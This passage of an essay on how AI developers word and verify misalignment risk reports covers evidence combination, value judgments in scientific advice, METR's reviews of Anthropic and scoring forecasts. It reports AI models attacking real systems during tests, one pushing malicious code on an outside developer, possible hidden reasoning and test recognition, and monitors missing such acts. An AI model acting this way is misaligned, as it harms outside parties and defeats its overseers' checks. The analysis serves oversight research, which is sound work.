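### Zadeh's two doctors

Evidence theory can also go badly wrong when experts disagree. The standard method for combining independent sources, Dempster's rule, multiplies their masses, discards every combination in which they contradict each other, and scales up the rest to total 1.

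The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known counterexample, which Sentz and Ferson retell. One doctor thinks that a patient has meningitis (99%) or a brain tumour (1%). A second doctor thinks the patient has concussion (99%) or a brain tumour (1%). The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and its combined mass is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides the tumour's mass by the 0.0001 that remains. The result is 1, which means the patient certainly has a brain tumour, although both doctors thought that very improbable.

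The same could happen with an AI model. Suppose one evaluator is 99% sure that a suspicious transcript shows role-play, another is 99% sure that it shows a trained habit, and both assign the remaining 1% to a hidden aim. Combining their judgments with Dempster's rule would then yield complete certainty that the model has a hidden aim.

Evidence theorists have several answers to Zadeh's example. *Zadeh Example*, a worked example for a statistics program, follows Rolf Haenni's argument that Zadeh set up the problem wrongly. Each doctor gave the other's diagnosis no chance, so at least one of them must be badly wrong. If the analyst assumes only that one or the other is right, the Plausibility of a tumour is about 2%. The analyst can also discount each doctor's opinion somewhat before combining them. If each doctor is treated as 90% reliable, Dempster's rule puts the Belief in a tumour at about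 1%. *DSmT*, which argues for a rival theory, objects that conflict doesn't show that either source is unreliable, and that the example gives no basis for choosing the size of the discount.

Yager's rule avoids the false certainty by treating conflict as ignorance. The invented scheming triplet is based on this rule. But in Zadeh's case it makes the Plausibility of a tumour 100%, even though both doctors agreed that a tumour was unlikely.

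Even without such extreme disagreement, the result depends heavily on what the experts meant. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both are simply ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32%. If they instead assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives about 4%. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of combination rules and their sometimes strange results are an important shortcoming. For a report on misalignment, it would be safer to print each team's triplet without combining them.

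### The weakest step in a long argument

Readers can miss the weakest step in a long argument when many of the other steps are strong. Barrett and colleagues also show how quickly small doubts add up. Their claim about taking a model offline rests on seven judgments. If these are independent and all necessary, each must be about 99.3% certain for the conclusion to be 95% certain. With their lower example figures, between 60% and 90% for each judgment, the conclusion is about 17% certain. Every added claim lowers the probability of the conclusion, so a careful report that states its assumptions can end up with a lower probability than one that leaves them out.

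Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. They conclude that the numbers are more useful for comparing parts of an argument than for giving a total. In their example, settling the doubt about whether the company would detect an attack raises the total from 17% to 25%, while settling the doubt about whether executives would switch the model off raises it only to 20%. The developer should therefore work on detection first, even if nobody trusts the 17% figure.

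Without a comparison of this kind, even the authors may not know which claims matter most. Bowman's team found that an issue with file permissions, which nobody had been tracking, was crucial to the argument on two or three of the nine routes. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic told readers that several of its claims would fail if the first one did. It could also have stated, for each claim, what the overall rating would be if that claim were false.

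## Whether evidence can be stated without policy judgment

In the invented scheming example, the company's release decision depended on which formula it used to handle what the auditors didn't know. A step that looks like arithmetic can therefore also settle how cautious to be, which complicates the view that authors should state the evidence and leave the decision to others.

### Why advisers try to keep the two apart

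The IPCC describes its reports as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. They may include the probable effect of two degrees of warming on harvests, but not advice on whether governments should accept that much warming. Kent similarly argued in a 1949 book that intelligence analysts should be close enough to policymakers to know what they need, but not so close that they lose their objectivity. The US directive on analytic standards forbids analysts to shape an assessment to suit a particular audience, agenda or policy.

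The "neutral advisor ideal", as Roussos (2023) calls it in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, combines the view that moral and political values should stay out of the core of science with the view that experts should inform decisions without making them. The main defence of this ideal is that voters choose politicians, not scientists, so scientists' own values should not steer policy unnoticed. Some developing countries had a similar worry when governments set up the IPCC. They were uneasy about its position between science and policy, because Western countries dominated climate science and might use it to dictate terms (Pearce and Mahony, 2023).

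The democratic argument fits AI companies less well, since nobody elected the executives who decide on a release either. But a regulator reading a risk report is in much the same position as a voter. The regulator wants to weigh the danger, and can't if the company has already weighed it and reports only the result.

### How much evidence is enough

The best-known argument that the separation must fail comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Rudner thought the usual arguments were weak. Everyone agrees that values influence which problems scientists study, and that scientists have prejudices, but a defender of neutrality can reply that neither is part of the scientific method. Rudner's own argument concerns the method itself:

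1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

We would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Statistical conventions don't remove the choice of how much evidence is enough. A researcher who tests at the common 5% level has accepted a rate of error that the data don't determine.

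*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) accepts most of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that if accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all and should report probabilities instead. Its example is a batch of polio vaccine that may or may not contain live virus. A doctor might give it to children and a vet might give it to pet monkeys, but the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify the use. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis for both uses will serve either the doctor or the vet badly. Applying the stricter standard to both doesn't help, because it would withhold vaccine that is good enough for the monkeys.

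AI models have even more varied uses than vaccines. Suppose evaluators put the chance that a model has a hidden aim at 3%. One firm wants it to sort invoices, where trusting a model with a hidden aim would do 10 times as much harm as doing without the model. The developer wants it to carry out safety research unsupervised, where trusting such a model would do 100 times as much harm. The first use makes sense if the chance is below 10%, and the second only if it is below 1%. Calling the model "safe" would therefore mislead the developer, and calling it "unsafe" would mislead the firm, but both could decide correctly if the evaluators reported "3%".

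Rudner had anticipated the reply. To report a probability of 3%, a scientist has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, and must again decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. This is consistent, but it leaves unclear what a scientist does when publishing a number. Jeffrey considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against the probabilistic view, and conceded that the view's difficulties might be fatal.

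In practice, the regress matters only when the estimate is imprecise. If the evaluators waver between 2% and 4%, the firm and the developer would each make the same decision with either figure, so it doesn't matter which one the evaluators report. Evidence about hidden aims rarely supports such a narrow range. In the invented scheming case, almost any threshold a company might choose lies between the Belief (4%) and the Plausibility (72%).

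### Values in the data

Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that the choices begin before anyone calculates a probability. In a study published in 1978, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and kept a fourth group as a control. After two years they killed the rats and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other teams re-examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. One of these reviews, sponsored by industry, helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

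Some slides were hard to classify. A pathologist who counts the doubtful ones as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous and risks needless regulation, while one who counts them as healthy tissue risks letting people be poisoned. Douglas concludes that pathologists have to consider which error is worse, and that they should do so openly.

Transcripts of AI models present the same problem. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers and got misalignment rates ranging from 3.7% to 12.9%. A developer who chooses the most lenient scoring has already made a judgment about errors, perhaps without noticing, even if the likelihood they then report is precisely defined.

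Douglas sees two difficulties with having the scorers record their uncertainty and carry it through to the final result. The practical difficulty is that epidemiologists often take causes of death from death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows the error rates well enough to include them in the calculation. The other is Rudner's regress, since an estimate of uncertainty may itself be wrong. Jeffrey had addressed this point, though only in a paragraph, while Douglas writes that, as far as she knows, Rudner's critics never had.

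Douglas distinguishes values from evidence and, as Roussos explains, allows values to influence a judgment only where the evidence leaves uncertainty, which rules out wishful thinking. A scorer may count a doubtful transcript as deceptive because missing a deception would be worse than raising a false alarm, but may not count a clearly honest transcript as deceptive for that reason.

### Can authors hedge their way out?

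In the dioxin case, the researchers could also have published the tumour counts under each reading of the slides. Betz (2013) generalizes this approach in *In defence of the value free ideal*. Scientists who can't establish a plain claim can establish a hedged one. They can report a range, repeat the analysis with several models, or state a result conditionally, as in "if these error rates are acceptable, then we find X". Unlike Jeffrey, Betz doesn't require a probability. Scientists who know almost nothing can report their ignorance, and that report will be well supported.

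Betz replies to the regress that authors can keep weakening a claim until it is as well confirmed as "coal burns". Such a claim could still be false, but policymakers don't worry about errors of that kind. His main example is the IPCC's guidance, whose scale runs from poorly understood quantities up to full probability distributions.

Observations are easy to state without policy judgment. Reporting that "the rate was 3.7% under the lenient setting and 12.9% under the strict one" requires no view about which error is worse. Judgments about a model's aims are harder to state this way. "This model may have a hidden aim" is almost certainly true, but it is true of every capable model, so it doesn't help a regulator tell one from another. "This model is unlikely to have a hidden aim" would be useful but could easily be wrong. Authors can probably always hedge enough to avoid being wrong, but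 they then have to decide how much usefulness to give up, and that depends on what readers need the statement for.

In *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, Stephen John also disputes the example, arguing that the panel still has to "translate" scientific claims for its audience. Betz's fallback is that value-free advice is an ideal to approach even if nobody fully reaches it. Climate scientists seem to agree, since the IPCC authors Gundersen interviewed for *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?* treated it as a guiding ideal for their advice to policymakers. This weaker version is the useful one for someone writing a system card, because it gives them a reason to remove the value judgments they can.

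### A belief on the border of two bands

Using defined terms may require a judgment that reporting plain numbers does not. Steele's *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012) defends Rudner's conclusion on the grounds that advisers often have to convert their beliefs into a coarse standard scale, such as the IPCC's. When a belief doesn't fit the scale neatly, they have to choose a term, and the choice depends on which mistake would be worse.

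Suppose an evaluator's credence (degree of belief) that a model is scheming is exactly 20%. On the US intelligence scale, this is the border between "very unlikely" (5–20%) and "unlikely" (20–45%), so both terms are correct. A reader who takes the middle of the band will infer 12.5% from "very unlikely" and 32.5% from "unlikely". If the company relies on that reading and releases models only when the chance is below 20%, the evaluator's choice of term determines whether the model is released. The evidence gives no reason to prefer either term. An evaluator who picks "unlikely" because missing a scheming model would be worse than delaying a release has made the judgment Rudner described.

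Steele's problem is common, even though few credences are exactly 20%, because real credences are imprecise. The table gives only one word for 22%, but an honest evaluator might say "somewhere between 15% and 25%", which crosses the border at 20%. If credences were spread evenly across the US scale, about 37% of them would straddle a border if each was blurred by three percentage points either way, and about 59% would with five points either way.

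The climate panel's nested ranges change the problem but don't remove it. An author whose credence lies between 8% and 12% can safely write "unlikely", which covers everything from 0% to 33%. "Very unlikely", which covers only 0% to 10%, would be more informative but might be false. The author has to weigh the harm of being wrong against the harm of being uninformative.

Coarse bands also have the advantage of being less sensitive to the influence of social values. If values slightly altered a model's results, an exact probability would change, but the claim would usually stay in the same band. Parker makes this point in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, in reply to the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who argues that social values have shaped climate models through countless small choices that nobody can now disentangle. Parker adds that many of those choices were merely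 practical, such as including a process because the team already had computer code for it.

Steele and Parker are each right about a different part of the scale. If an evaluator's values shift a credence from 30% to 33%, the word "unlikely" covers both figures, so the reader doesn't see the shift. If they shift it from 19% to 22%, the word changes and the reader's estimate jumps by 20 points. Printing the evaluator's own range, "15–25%", avoids the jump. Steele's argument is therefore a strong objection to reports that use words alone, but a weak one to reports that also print a range. Rudner's regress still applies, since someone could ask why the range isn't 10–30%, but the answer would seldom change the decision as much as the choice between two words.

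### Where judgment enters a misalignment report

The first judgment is what to assess. Roussos complains that philosophers have concentrated on how scientists estimate probabilities and neglected how scientists help decide which questions matter. A speaker at a July 2026 philosophy conference (AAP 2026) made a similar point about the IPCC, arguing that advisers necessarily help choose which actions and outcomes to consider.

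In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's requirement on sabotage concerns acts "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a global catastrophe", and considers this a high bar. Claude Mythos 5's attempt to push malicious code on an outside developer would presumably fall far below it. A company could therefore accurately report a very low risk of catastrophe from a model that often attacks strangers in hacking tests. Better probability terms also can't help with a danger that the policy leaves out. Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 version dropped cyber operations from the dangers to check for, although OpenAI and Google both test for them.

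Words such as "negligible" also contain a judgment, because whether a chance is small enough to neglect depends on what is at stake. A 1 in 10,000 chance of spoiling a spreadsheet is negligible, but the same chance of a catastrophe is not. In a later book, which Betz quotes, Douglas argues that deciding an uncertainty is unimportant "is always a moral judgment". "Very low but not negligible", the phrase in Anthropic's first ratings, therefore mixes an estimate with a view about what deserves attention. "Significant" and "acceptable" do the same. Authors can usually replace these words with a figure.

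"Sabotage" and "deception" are harder to replace because they both describe conduct and condemn it. Betz treats this as a separate objection to value-free science and leaves it unanswered. The practical remedy is to describe the conduct before labeling it, so that a reader who rejects the label still has the facts.

Rounding up for caution is the clearest case of policy judgment entering a statement of evidence. When Anthropic moved its rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, it apparently required stronger evidence for "very low" because a mistake would be grave. That may have been wise, but readers can't easily remove the margin and may add their own. If the testers double a 1% estimate to be safe, and the report's writers and then the board each double it again, the board will act on 8%, a figure that nobody believes. The report should give the best estimate and, separately, the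 recommended margin. This would suit both sides of the philosophical dispute, since Jeffrey wanted the probability kept free of the decision and Rudner thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about their value judgments.

### When a rating triggers a duty

The division of labour also depends on evaluators having no stake in how their rating is used. If a rating can oblige the company to delay a release or pay for new safeguards, evaluators know the consequences of each rating they might give. They may bias the result without being dishonest, by resolving each doubtful point in the convenient direction.

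Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy tied required protections to "AI Safety Levels". In the 2026 version, as Mowshowitz describes it, the company instead has to make a "strong argument" that it has guarded against each danger, and a risk report doesn't block a release whatever it contains. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky considers this an advantage because authors can be more candid when what they write has no automatic consequences. Mowshowitz agrees that it makes the reports more likely to be honest, but objects that Anthropic now judges its own arguments, and that a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough. Under the old levels, the company at least had to act as promised or admit that it hadn't.

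The new reports still inform release decisions. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that a model adds little to the risk competitors already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance, must also approve the report.

When a rating triggers a required action, it has force, but its authors have a motive to keep it mild. Removing the trigger removes both the force and the motive. A company could reduce the conflict by tying duties to numbers and observations instead of adjectives. For example, it might commit in advance to delay a release if the upper end of the estimated range exceeds 5%, or if a model disables its monitoring in any test. Authors could still be tempted to narrow the range, but a critic could challenge their figures much more easily than a word like "low".

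### Mildness or alarm?

If values affect the wording, it would help to know in which direction. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) compared projections with what later happened and found that scientists had underestimated several important effects of warming, particularly in the IPCC's assessments of physical science. Overestimates also occurred, but less often. The paper calls this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and suggests that it came from professional norms such as restraint and moderation. Scientists may seem less objective when they report a dramatic estimate, even if it is the best one.

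Some of those underestimates may have come from ignorance rather than bias, since a model that omits a poorly understood process can be wrong even if nobody was timid. Still, the proposed cause is plausible, and it fits with the disappearance of low-certainty findings from the panel's summaries.

AI developers have the same reason to sound moderate, and a commercial one too. Anthropic was less worried than the facts warranted when the weapons filters were not running, and again when it did not find the attacks on real websites until a later review.

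Researchers who publish individual experiments have different incentives. A report that a model resisted shutdown gets more attention than a report that it misunderstood its instructions, though the second description turned out to fit much of the shutdown result better. Summerfield and colleagues point out that many of these researchers also already expect danger.

The likelier bias therefore probably depends on who is writing. A developer's overall ratings are more likely to be too mild, while the framing of striking experiments is more likely to be too alarming. This conclusion rests on only a few cases, and the August change to the misalignment rating isn't another one, because it added a margin for caution rather than correcting the earlier rating. Readers can't assume that the two biases cancel out, because a regulator may read only the risk report and a journalist only the experiment.

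### Bodies that report without recommending

The *International AI Safety Report* assesses AI but leaves policy to governments, and its 2026 edition, like the one before, makes no specific policy recommendations. The report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to its advisory panel. Its writers have the final say over its content, so governments can't bargain over each sentence as they do at the IPCC.

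Bengio and colleagues discuss the strength of the evidence and point out gaps in it, but they don't appear to grade their findings on a published scale. A policymaker can learn from the report that evidence on some danger is limited, but can't tell whether "limited" means the same thing in another chapter. The report shares the IPCC's neutrality on policy but not its calibrated vocabulary, which shows that a report can have one without the other. That neutrality also makes the vocabulary easier to add, since the report's mandate wouldn't have to change.

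The United Nations General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and it must produce an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a phrase close to the IPCC's wording. The Assembly did not prescribe a scale for grading evidence, so the panel can choose one.

The Assembly, however, restricted the panel to non-military uses of AI, which was a political decision about which questions the scientists may answer. No matter how neutrally they word their findings, governments won't learn from the panel how likely a misaligned model is to cause harm inside a weapons system.

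## Who should make these judgments, and whether they can be checked

An AI developer knows more about its own model than anyone else. It ran the training, holds the transcripts, and can question the people who built the safeguards. But it also wants to sell the model, and a bad rating would make that harder. Outsiders can be blunter, but they see only what the developer shows them.

The evaluator METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on misalignment since 2025. METR has no financial relationship with Anthropic, according to Bowman's talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. Anthropic still decides what METR sees and, to a varying degree, what it may publish.

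### METR's reviews of Anthropic

For the October 2025 review, METR received the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team and samples from the alignment tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, for instance that training had not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about scheming. To catch misstatements, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but managed to interview only one.

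The checklist was worth the trouble. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it may teach a model to stop writing down bad intentions while still having them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Without METR's question, readers would have had a more reassuring report and no way to know it was wrong.

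METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it was less sure than Anthropic that the tests would have exposed a problem, because Claude Opus 4 might do "instinctual" misaligned reasoning and recognise tests without writing any of this down. METR considered such hidden reasoning unlikely, but wrote that the disagreement "slightly reduced" its confidence in the conclusion. It also called the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body, much as Anthropic did in a system card the following June, so reviewers need defined terms as much as developers do.

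The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, concerned Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers marked how far they agreed with each of Anthropic's claims. They were "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. Their reasons included misbehaviour that the assessment had missed and the lack of any thorough study of evaluation awareness. They still agreed with the overall rating, but said they would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

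METR also disliked the main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities, a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could be turned into a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had originally answered otherwise, with three calling it likely and two calling it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR suspected that the follow-up had pressured them, though it could not tell how much.

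Anthropic revised its report in response. In the second version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, based on the text of 3 March 2026, the reviewers dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. They moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, but remained uncertain whether the model could hide such goals.

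METR gave no probability for the overall risk in any of these reviews, which makes its agreement with Anthropic less informative. If Anthropic meant "below 1 in 1,000" by "very low" and METR meant "below 1 in 50", both could endorse the phrase even though their upper limits differed by a factor of twenty. A reviewer who wrote down a range before reading the company's rating would expose such a gap and be less likely to be swayed by that rating.

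Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August 2026 report on METR's behalf. They had less information than the earlier reviewers and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Two more METR assessments followed in November. Both concern how much AI speeds up AI research, which is a different danger, but they are useful for comparing how much access reviewers had.

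| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, test samples, checklist answers | Review before publication; no changes made |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could veto; METR reworded one minor point |
| October 2026 | The internal report only | Could veto or redact; no redactions, and METR's conclusions stayed the same |
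| November 2026 (research speed-up) | Extensive non-public data | Could redact, but METR could disclose that it had |

The November work came after Anthropic changed its terms. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It also set a standard of independence under which evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

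Better access did not make the evidence more public. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment where they previously relied on Anthropic's. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

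METR could still disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is more useful than most because people can use measurements to argue about whether a threshold has been crossed.

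### Scoring a forecaster

Someone who has no access can still judge a forecaster by results. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Over *N* forecasts, it averages the squared gaps between the stated probabilities *p* and the outcomes *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if not):

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Suppose a developer had published these four invented forecasts:

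| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another team finds a hidden behaviour that the audit missed | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| A search of old transcripts finds a serious incident nobody had noticed | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| The next model recognises most of the tests | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| The monitor catches at least 90% of planted sabotage | 60% | No | 0.36 |

The penalties add up to 1.27, so the score is about 0.32. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. Nearly two thirds of the total comes from the undiscovered incident. If the developer had given that incident a 30% chance, its score would have been about 0.24. The penalty is squared to penalize confident mistakes heavily.

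The score combines two skills, calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. If a company rates every danger at 5% and one in twenty occurs, it is perfectly calibrated and its score of about 0.05 looks excellent, even though its ratings don't distinguish the more likely dangers from the less likely ones.

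David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, applied this kind of scoring to 1,514 forecasts from the Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts had added figures out of ten to their probability terms. Calibration and discrimination were both very good. The forecasts explained about 76% of the variation in outcomes, and senior analysts showed better discrimination than junior ones.

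The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they thought probable happened more often than their figures implied, and events they thought improbable happened less often. They were more underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered more to policy. Even so, they made few forecasts between 40% and 60%. Mandel and Barnes could correct much of the error afterwards by moving the figures towards the extremes.

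Barnes was the manager who had promoted the numbers, but the result is still encouraging because it shows that people who assess secret and incomplete evidence can build a record that others can score. It also suggests that if a developer rounds its ratings up for caution, readers could use a record of its numbers and outcomes to measure the habit and allow for it. If the ratings were only "very low" and "low", even a scorer who knew every outcome would have to guess which probabilities the words stood for. That is a worse problem than the small loss of accuracy from sorting probabilities into bands.

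### What could count as an outcome

The Canadian analysts forecast events that other people could see, such as whether a coup would happen by December. It may never become clear whether Claude Opus 4 had a hidden aim, and a catastrophe that would settle the matter is what everyone is trying to prevent. Most of the main claims in a risk report therefore can't be scored, but many of the supporting claims can be if someone writes down in advance what would count against them.

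The contents list of the August 2026 report has separate headings for four limitations, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes and that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than it believes. Anthropic could turn these two statements into forecasts by stating what it believes. For example, it could publish a range for how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and let an outside team measure the rate with a method Anthropic had not used.

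In 2025 METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about model performance ahead of time. In 2026 it complained that Anthropic had never said what frequency or kind of misaligned behaviour would contradict its conclusion. Without such a statement, Anthropic can call each small incident consistent with very low risk, perhaps correctly, however many there are.

Planted faults are another possible proxy. Researchers train a model to misbehave in a known way, then test whether auditors who haven't been told what the fault is can find it, so there is a correct answer to check against. It is difficult to make the exercise hard enough. Auditors had succeeded in the trials Anthropic cited in 2025, but METR found this unsurprising because the planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger. Success on those showed little about whether auditors could find rare or subtle misalignment.

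These proxies are also better at showing that a forecast was wrong than at confirming that it was right. If a later audit finds something a report called very unlikely, the forecast has failed. If the audit finds nothing, either the forecast was right or the auditors missed the problem. Scoring every clean audit as a correct forecast will therefore give the companies with the worst audits scores that are too high. Each audit result should come with an estimate of how often the same auditors find deliberately planted faults.

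Small probabilities are also hard to check, because testing them takes a very long record. Suppose a company rates 50 independent claims at a 1% chance of failure, and none fails. That would happen about 61% of the time if the company was right, and about 22% of the time if the true chance was 3%. Seven reports with eight claims each would therefore do little to distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance. Although a scoring record can show whether a company's use of "unlikely" is reliable, it can't establish that a catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening.

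A developer that chooses its own forecasts will be tempted to choose easy ones, and could score well by predicting that its next model will be better at coding. Reviewers or regulators should write at least some of the forecast questions, and someone other than the developer should determine the outcomes.

### Anthropic's search of its old test runs

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic reviewed its evaluation records and found that models had attacked real systems during tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The review was close to the kind of check described here, although nobody had planned it as one. It tested an assumption behind many of the company's ratings, that serious misbehaviour would be noticed.

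*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first search was incomplete. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic also admits that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

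According to the company, the models never tried to conceal evidence of what they had done, yet one incident went undetected in the records for about seven months. This makes the result more worrying for claims about detection, because a model that did try to hide its actions would presumably be harder to catch.

The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model METR reviewed in February and March. METR had been somewhat reassured by the lack of major incidents in public use. The January incident doesn't contradict that, because it happened in testing, with safeguards off, and involved a version that was never released. But an absence of known incidents is only as informative as the search for them. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has done something serious, then hears that the company knows of nothing. The reader's estimate should fall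 to about 2% if the company would notice 90% of such cases, but only to about 16% if it would notice 25%.

All four incidents came from exercises built by the same outside partner, with the same kind of configuration error, so they are closer to one failure than to four and don't justify concluding that Anthropic notices 0% of serious incidents. Anthropic has since added monitoring. When it replayed the incidents, its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case, because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated.

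The search is much weaker evidence about hidden aims. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, so the incidents don't refute its view that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, but they do weaken one of the reasons for it. It is hard to say by how much, because Anthropic had never published a probability that it would notice such an incident. If it had said 90%, the squared-error penalty would have been 0.81, and everyone could have seen the mistake.

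METR is to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred. Its first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. If it finds a fifth incident, or a motive that Anthropic ruled out, that will be another outcome to score.

### What the rules ask for

Developers now have legal and voluntary duties to report on these risks, but the rules mostly concern what to assess and whom to tell.

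The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to addressing wording. It is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, including loss of control, and send a model report to the EU's AI Office. They must also explain why they consider the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. In many cases, they must also use independent outside evaluators.

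The code lets signatories express the estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or numbers. In one of its examples, a matrix entry gives the probability as "unlikely" without defining the word. Two companies could therefore send the AI Office the same word for a 5% risk and a 40% risk, and both would have followed the code. The public often can't check either estimate, because signatories only have to publish summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk.

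California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework. With each new model, they must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risk from models they use internally. The law does not set a scale for likelihood or confidence.

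It does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. That ban would be easier to enforce if the terms had definitions. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that "very low" was false if the company never said what it meant, but could more easily challenge a published "below 1%" if the company's internal estimate was 15%.

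SB 53 may also help to supply outcomes for checking these judgments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A series of such reports could be compared with earlier claims that the behaviour was unlikely, but it would include only deception that the developer had noticed.

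In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic says they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but the pledge does not specify how those evaluators should grade what they find. Anthropic names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as its evaluators, and in October it was in early discussions with several other organisations.

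Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks talk of auditing is premature because companies' safety claims are still too general for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers can form their own view and tell good evaluators from lenient ones. Companies' present claims do seem too general, which is a reason to make them more precise, since an auditor who can't test a company's statements will end up certifying its paperwork instead.

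### A reporting standard that could be adapted

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) offer a practical template in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, a report should explain how each test is relevant to the threat, how the testers built and scored it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how people performed on the same task. It should also give the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty.

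The rules on interpretation are the most useful for misalignment. Developers should state what results would have overturned their conclusion and whether they decided this in advance. They should also disclose how long staff had to interpret the results and whether anyone inside the company disagreed. If Anthropic had followed these rules for its survey of 16 employees, it would have written down beforehand how many positive answers would count as a warning. It could then have judged whether the five it received met that threshold before following up on them.

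STREAM doesn't define likelihood terms either, and tests for hidden aims need an extra entry on evaluation awareness, because a model has more reason to behave differently when it detects them. But its approach combines easily with calibrated wording. A developer could attach to each graded claim an observation that would count against it, a date and the name of whoever decides. For example, with an illustrative figure:

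> METR is unlikely (20–30% chance) to report, by 30 June 2027, a serious incident from before September 2026 that Anthropic had not disclosed. METR decides what counts as serious and publishes its criteria before it starts.
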